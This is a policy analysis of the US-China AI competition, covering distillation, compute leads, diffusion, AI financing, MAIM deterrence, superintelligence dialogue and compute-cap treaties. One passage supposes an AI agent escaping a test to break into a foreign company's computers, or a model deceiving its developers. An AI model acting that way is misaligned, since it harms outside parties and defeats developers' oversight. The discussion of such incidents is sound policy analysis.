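Distillation can narrow the largest builder's lead, because it lets other developers train on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They also warned that relying too much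 on distillation could stifle original work.

Distillation transfers some abilities more easily than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a very small Qwen model, that model scored 84% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97% for R1. On hard science questions it scored 34%, against R1's 72%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 codes so much better than it hacks.

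American and Chinese sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor among several, including better engineering and data. In CFR's *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition*, the analyst McGuire says that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests distillation, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude's answers posted on the web.

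A better test began when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It is late partly because of these safeguards, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and new American limits on rented chips could delay it further. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. Gul argues that China's strength is having dozens of capable developers, so one company's delay need not hold back the rest, but a shortage that affects all of them would.

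Theft would be faster than any of these routes, because stolen weights contain everything the leader's training produced. The thief would need only the chips to run them. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Such access is much less serious than copying the weights, but it shows that restricting who may use a model is not enough to protect it.

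### What a compute lead is worth

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and that better methods raise the efficiency of training by a factor of *g* each year. If the follower's compute stays the same, it reaches the leader's present level after

*t* = log R / log *g* years.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute (R = 10) reaches the leader's current level in 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year (*g* = 3). But the leader can use better methods too, so the follower remains 2.1 years behind.

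The answer depends heavily on *g*, about which researchers disagree:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months |

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest rate, counting only gains from better algorithms with data and model size fixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times per year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest rate, tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level. That method also captures gains from better data and distillation, so it is closer to a follower's experience. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives the current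 range as 3 to 60.

Both sides are also buying more chips. The safety report finds that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute grows that fast too, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year (3 × 5), and the delay falls from 2.1 years to 10 months. If distillation also cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three, the delay is about five months. The measured gaps of seven or eight months fall between these results, so a tenfold shortage of compute is compatible with a short delay.

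The delay lengthens only if the leader grows faster than the follower. The next table starts from the 10-month delay and changes one or both growth rates from today.

| What changes | Delay after three years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 months |
| The follower's compute triples each year, while the leader's still grows fivefold | 17 months |
| The leader's efficiency improves 9 times a year, while the follower's still triples | 18 months |
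| Both | 22 months |

The leader would reach the ninefold rate if AI doubled the speed of its efficiency research, because two years of tripling would fit into one. This speed-up may have begun. The evaluator METR went inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times.

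China's compute may also grow more slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Larger companies may gain more than smaller ones from the same idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The first was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second was the better balance between model size and amount of training text that DeepMind found with Chinchilla.

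But the 18-month and 22-month results assume that none of the leader's new methods reach the follower, which would be very unusual. Chinese developers can also use AI to speed up their own research. A compute lead can still compound, most likely through AI that automates research. Even in the last row, though, the follower reaches today's American level in about a year, which is a problem for anyone who needs a permanent lead.

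### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a short lead in invention decides much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, matter more to a country's rise than dominance of a new, fast-growing industry. He thinks these technologies raise productivity only after decades of spreading through the economy, so the country with the most people able to adapt them to ordinary work comes out ahead.

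Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he credits Britain's rise to the spread of machinery through many trades, helped by its large supply of skilled mechanics, more than to its cotton industry. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, with engineering schools to train the people who used them. In the third, Japan became so strong in consumer electronics and memory chips that many Americans expected it to overtake them. It never did, Ding argues, because the United States spread computers more widely and trained more software engineers.

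Ding's account relies on only three cases, and historians can dispute which technology mattered most in each. It is also mainly about economic growth, whereas a government that gains a new way to break into computers can use it within weeks. The most serious objection is that AI might remove the limit he describes. Unlike electric motors, which could not train electricians, a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adapting itself, so the country that invented it might also spread it fastest. Epoch AI's essay on followers similarly argues that raw capability will matter much more as AGI approaches.

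Several American writers have applied this kind of argument to China. According to CSIS, Eric Schmidt, a former chair of the national commission on AI, and Selina Xu argue that AGI has distracted American companies while China concentrates on useful applications. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks what could happen in six months to put the first country to reach AGI in a categorically different position. He suspects the United States may be racing toward the wrong finish line, and notes that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 while American factories installed 34,000.

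But robot adoption is only one kind of diffusion, and CSIS doubts that China is ahead overall. In a 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. A McKinsey survey in 2025 found almost equal adoption in the two regions. Microsoft then estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI but only 15.4% of working-age Chinese, although China's larger population gave it 2.6 times as many users. Some American adoption depends on Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for customer service. Ding himself thought the United States was better placed than China to spread AI.

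The armed forces may have the widest gap between invention and use. According to Graylin, the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and reports suggest that it planned operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. If so, a lead of several months over China could disappear before the military used the better model.

Software companies have a milder version of this problem. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only part of the job, which may explain the gap. If it took 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest (deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval) took as long as before, writing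 code 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30%. A company could remove some of the delays in those other steps by reorganising, but a better model alone would not remove them.

### Whether investors will keep paying

A scale-first strategy also needs somebody to keep buying chips. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, Google invests in Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for computing power. If a company in Anthropic's position gets into trouble, its investors can lose both their stake and a large customer.

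The spending has already used up some companies' spare cash. The Next Web reported in October that Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on equipment and buildings than their businesses brought in. Both can borrow for years, but lenders will want evidence of future profits.

The best reply is that revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. Todd's review of AI forecasts found that superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By his count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Their costs are rising quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and that this spending is quadrupling each year. The revenue growth shows that customers want the product, but it doesn't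 establish that sales will cover the cost of the data centres.

Cheaper models could also take the customers. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving 5% that may go to OpenAI or Anthropic. The same article reports that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. If every frontier query cost 50 times as much as an open-model query, the 5% would bring in 72% of the revenue. If it cost ten times as much, the share would fall to 34%. American developers can therefore lose most of the traffic and still do well, provided that customers will pay a large premium for the hardest work, and that premium depends on keeping the lead.

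A financial crash would leave existing American data centres intact, but it could stop companies from adding to them while Chinese companies kept building. Chinese developers would also have difficulties. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and CSIS notes that many Chinese technology firms raise money on American stock markets. The wider American economy is also exposed to a crash. Excluding data centre equipment and software, it grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, by CSIS's figures.

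### What a mixed strategy would fund

Private companies already pay for scale, so another $1 billion of public money would add about 0.14% to what the four largest builders are spending in 2026. The same sum is more than twice the Genesis Mission's funding in the Senate's draft budget. A government that wanted both a lead and the benefits of using it would leave most of the data centres to the companies and spend its own money on work they have less reason to fund.

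The policy would start with security, because stolen weights could wipe out a lead that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It would pay for more people and computers to certify models, so that the armed forces and civilian agencies could use new ones within weeks. CAISI would get money for more tests that developers can't train on, since officials who don't know whether the gap is two months or eight can't judge how much a delay would matter. Public laboratories would get computing time to look for new methods. Power lines would be worth building whichever forecast is right, because factories and homes can use them if data centres don't.

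Ding's work suggests spending more on technical colleges and engineering courses and helping small firms that have no AI specialists. Graylin would add American open-weight models, which would compete with Chinese ones abroad, though Chinese developers could also build on them.

The balance depends on when superintelligence might arrive. A government that expects it within three years should put security and testing first, because a student who starts an engineering degree today will not have finished by then. If superintelligence is decades away, training engineers could well do more for the country than another year at the frontier.

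## Deterrence and agreement between rivals

A lead of several months is too short to rely on, so the United States has to plan for a rival that stays close behind. Some strategists expect each country to deter the other by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. Others want the United States and China to agree on limits to what each may build. The two governments have begun to talk, but not yet about such limits.

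### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, about six weeks after his advertisement urging Trump to win the AI war, Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national commission on AI. The paper argued that no great power would let another win that war. According to the paper, a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it controls the system or loses control of it, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. The paper called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

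MAD deters a state from launching nuclear missiles through the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM works by prevention. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less reassuring now, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran five months after the paper appeared.

For the threat to work, a government needs four things:

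- **Detection.** It must know how far its rival has got, from spying or from agreed inspections.
- **A known red line.** The rival must understand what would provoke sabotage. The main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves.
- **Means to disrupt.** Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are vulnerable because they depend on enormous, conspicuous data centres and a fragile supply of chips.
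- **Control of escalation.** Governments would start with mild interference and become more severe in steps, so that the rival had several chances to back down.

### What the critics dispute

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argued that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged.

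Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 points to a government, giving up AI is worth 0, and suffering sabotage costs 10. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, racing is worth

100(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 100 − 110*p*.

Racing is then the better choice unless sabotage has more than a 91% chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments should aim their threats at the riskiest kinds of development, such as a recursion. The rival could then keep its ordinary AI. If keeping it is worth 50 points, a 46% chance of successful sabotage is enough to make racing the worse choice.

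This is a good answer if both sides can distinguish ordinary AI work from recursive self-improvement. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that they can, because a country can approach recursive self-improvement in steps too small to justify an attack. Events in 2026 support them. AI now does a large and growing share of the research at Anthropic, according to METR, and no government has publicly threatened sabotage over it.

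Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating, and no rival has tested this threat. But both sides would recognise a national blackout, whereas automated research looks much like earlier research done with fewer people.

David Abecassis makes a related point about detection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to win governments the right to inspect. Abecassis finds this circular, since a government can't credibly punish a violation that it needs inspections to see. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja think that spying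 is enough at first, because most AI companies have poor security, and that inspections could come later. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis thinks it might be too quick for anyone to respond.

It is also unclear whether sabotage would stop a project. In the war games Abecassis had seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. He admits that this is a small sample. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect sabotage to cause delay at most, though they count a slowdown on both sides as an advantage. They worry that developers will learn to resist milder interference, which would leave only military force and make the stand-off much more dangerous.

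A government can't fully pursue both MAIM and the strategy of protecting a lead, because they conflict over security. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. But a model that China can easily observe is probably also easier to steal, and stolen weights would wipe out the American lead.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them, including clear attribution of an attack, and may lack the other three, including weapons that survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja fairly object that attribution and surviving weapons matter only for revenge. Fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible. But it would still be difficult to make the threat believable. A 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response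 to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later tried to quantify the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American development enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Raising or lowering each estimate by ten percentage points changes the result to 39% or 15%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but even 15% is too high to ignore when the alternative might be war.

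### Preventive attack and Taiwan

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing to superintelligence, which would tempt rivals to attack even without MAIM. They are partly right, but they also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage, and a doctrine that makes attacks on data centres more acceptable could make them more likely.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines when states might use force to gain the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI argues that this research poses a dilemma. Leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to consider an attack, so teaching them how much is at stake could make war more likely. Keeping them ignorant would be worse in other ways, because they would not prepare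 for accidents or loss of control.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, officials may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States accepted that risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and that clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would make an attack more likely.

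A war over Taiwan would slow American AI even if nobody attacked a data centre in the United States, because American developers depend on the island's chip factories. Delaney also thinks that attacks on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. China would have many other reasons for such a war, so chips need not be the main one.

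Taiwan is also a useful comparison for red lines. Washington deliberately leaves unclear how it would respond to an invasion, as MIRI notes, but everyone knows what an invasion is. With AI, it is unclear both which act would cross a red line and what the response would be.

The United States could reduce China's fear by promising not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. Delaney suggests writing this promise into the rules that govern how American models behave, and requiring the models to block any attempt to build a successor without it. Chinese officials would need a way to verify that the rule was in place and that the Americans could not remove it after winning the race.

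Two of the RAND critics have proposed alternatives to sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Mueller co-wrote the "rideout" strategy, which also emphasises resilience. Both approaches make a rival's success less frightening, so they lower the temptation to attack without requiring anyone to identify when superintelligence is near.

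### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to government talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi came to Washington in September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), also said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence".

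CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China both announced the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign company's computers seems an obvious case, but it is less clear whether the channel would cover a model that deceives its developers without harming anyone outside the company.

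The American and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's new term, but this does not commit China to using it. In November the Communist Party's theory journal still used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

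Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In China's account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. Under the new federal vocabulary, he could have meant any AI.

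Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the same interview he described the rule as covering "major" military operations, which is much narrower. A missile-defence system that fires automatically would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

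| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry confirmed plans for one in May | Yes |
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet | Government statement | Yes, but without a definition of "incident" |
| The name "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Ministry "respects" the change | Only the American side records an agreement |
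| Guardrails, November | Trump said some were needed | Keep AI under human control | No agreed details |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | No matching written statement | No |

The White House expected the "next" exchange in the dialogue by November, which suggests that it counted Bessent's talks with Chinese officials before the September summit as the first. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue since September. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

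Officials have also limited the scope of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The two countries could still share warnings and reach narrow agreements under that limit, but a treaty with international inspectors would be hard to reconcile with it.

### What a limit on frontier AI would need

A limit on frontier development would need a quantity both sides can measure, inspectors to check it, and a way to respond to cheating. A draft treaty that Abecassis and other MIRI researchers published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tries to provide all three. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train DeepSeek's R1. Anyone with a group of chips more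 powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them at a declared and monitored site. Members could demand inspections and respond to violations with measures ranging from sanctions to military force.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI like a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is useful throughout the economy. Chips are the easiest thing to count, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would have to learn what each data centre was doing without seeing trade secrets or private messages. Hendrycks and Khoja mention early work on verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. A chip's location does not show what it is computing, so a treaty would need both location checks and inspections.

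Better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap. At the practical speed assumed earlier for a high-end 2023 chip, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 960 chips one month. The table shows how many chips would later be needed to train an equally capable model in a month, under three of researchers' estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | At signing | After 3 years | After 5 years |
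|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 960 chips | 235 | 92 |
| 3 times | 960 chips | 36 | 4 |
| 6 times | 960 chips | 4 | Fewer than 1 |

If efficiency triples each year, the job will fall below the treaty's 16-chip threshold in less than four years. A cheat could get below the threshold sooner by using fewer chips for longer. Developers who obeyed the cap would also keep improving their models. If today's best model took 10²⁷ operations to train, a legal run would match it after about 6.3 years at the same rate of efficiency growth.

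The erosion might be slower in practice. AI companies use most of their compute on experiments, so a limit on chips would also slow the search for better algorithms. The MIRI draft also bans research that would make the limits ineffective. This addresses an important weakness in the limits but is much harder to enforce, since a new idea may need only a few researchers and a small computer. Negotiators could also lower the cap regularly, though this would outlaw models that had been legal the year before. Any of these measures could give safety researchers useful extra years, but a fixed compute cap would not prevent superintelligence indefinitely.

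Responding to cheating is also difficult. If both countries kept their data centres for ordinary services, either could resume frontier training as soon as it caught the other breaking the rules. That makes cheating less attractive, but a treaty could also collapse very quickly. The MIRI draft allows force as a last resort, which brings back many of the problems of MAIM. The treaty would at least give inspectors a written rule to apply, so governments would have less reason to act on a guess.

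### Bargaining during the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated while competing for most of the Cold War. In August 1969 the Senate narrowly let an American missile-defence system go ahead, and talks on limiting strategic weapons opened that November. Both countries kept developing weapons during the talks, and in 1972 they signed a treaty restricting missile defences and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Washington can therefore negotiate without first abandoning competition. Bessent made much the same point about the Shenzhen talks, which came three days after new chip restrictions.

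The 1972 agreement also shows that a country can comply with an arms limit and still expand its arsenal. It limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States replaced 550 older land-based missiles carrying one warhead each with new ones carrying three, adding 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. Better algorithms could similarly let a country build more capable AI without exceeding a cap on compute.

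Inspection mattered too. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous programme after signing it. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the missile-defence treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Software is closer to biological weapons in being hard to detect, although the largest data centres are as visible as a radar.

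The comparison with Cold War arms control is weakest on what a cheater could gain. As Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, a few hidden missiles would not have decided the Cold War, but a hidden AI project might decide this contest if a short lead is enough. Most AI also belongs to private companies with customers, while the missiles belonged to governments that had no commercial use for them.

The 1946 negotiations over atomic weapons may be more relevant to plans for winning first and bargaining later. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under international control but would keep its bombs until inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, rejected the plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Aschenbrenner's proposal to build a two-year lead and then offer China a deal could meet the same distrust.

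NIPP raises the opposite worry, that China gains from any slowdown because it is behind. A common cap would let the country that is behind catch up to the limit while the leader waited. The United States accepted fewer land-based missile launchers than the Soviet Union in the 1972 interim agreement, 1,054 against 1,618. But it was ahead in bombers and in putting several warheads on one missile, which the agreement did not restrict. An AI agreement could also leave each country some advantages, such as America's chips and China's factories, if both thought the restriction on superintelligence was worth more.

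The closest precedent for the new incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up, after the Cuban missile crisis. The agreement did not limit any weapons, but less than two months later the two governments signed a ban on most nuclear tests. They took almost nine more years to agree on any limit to their missiles.
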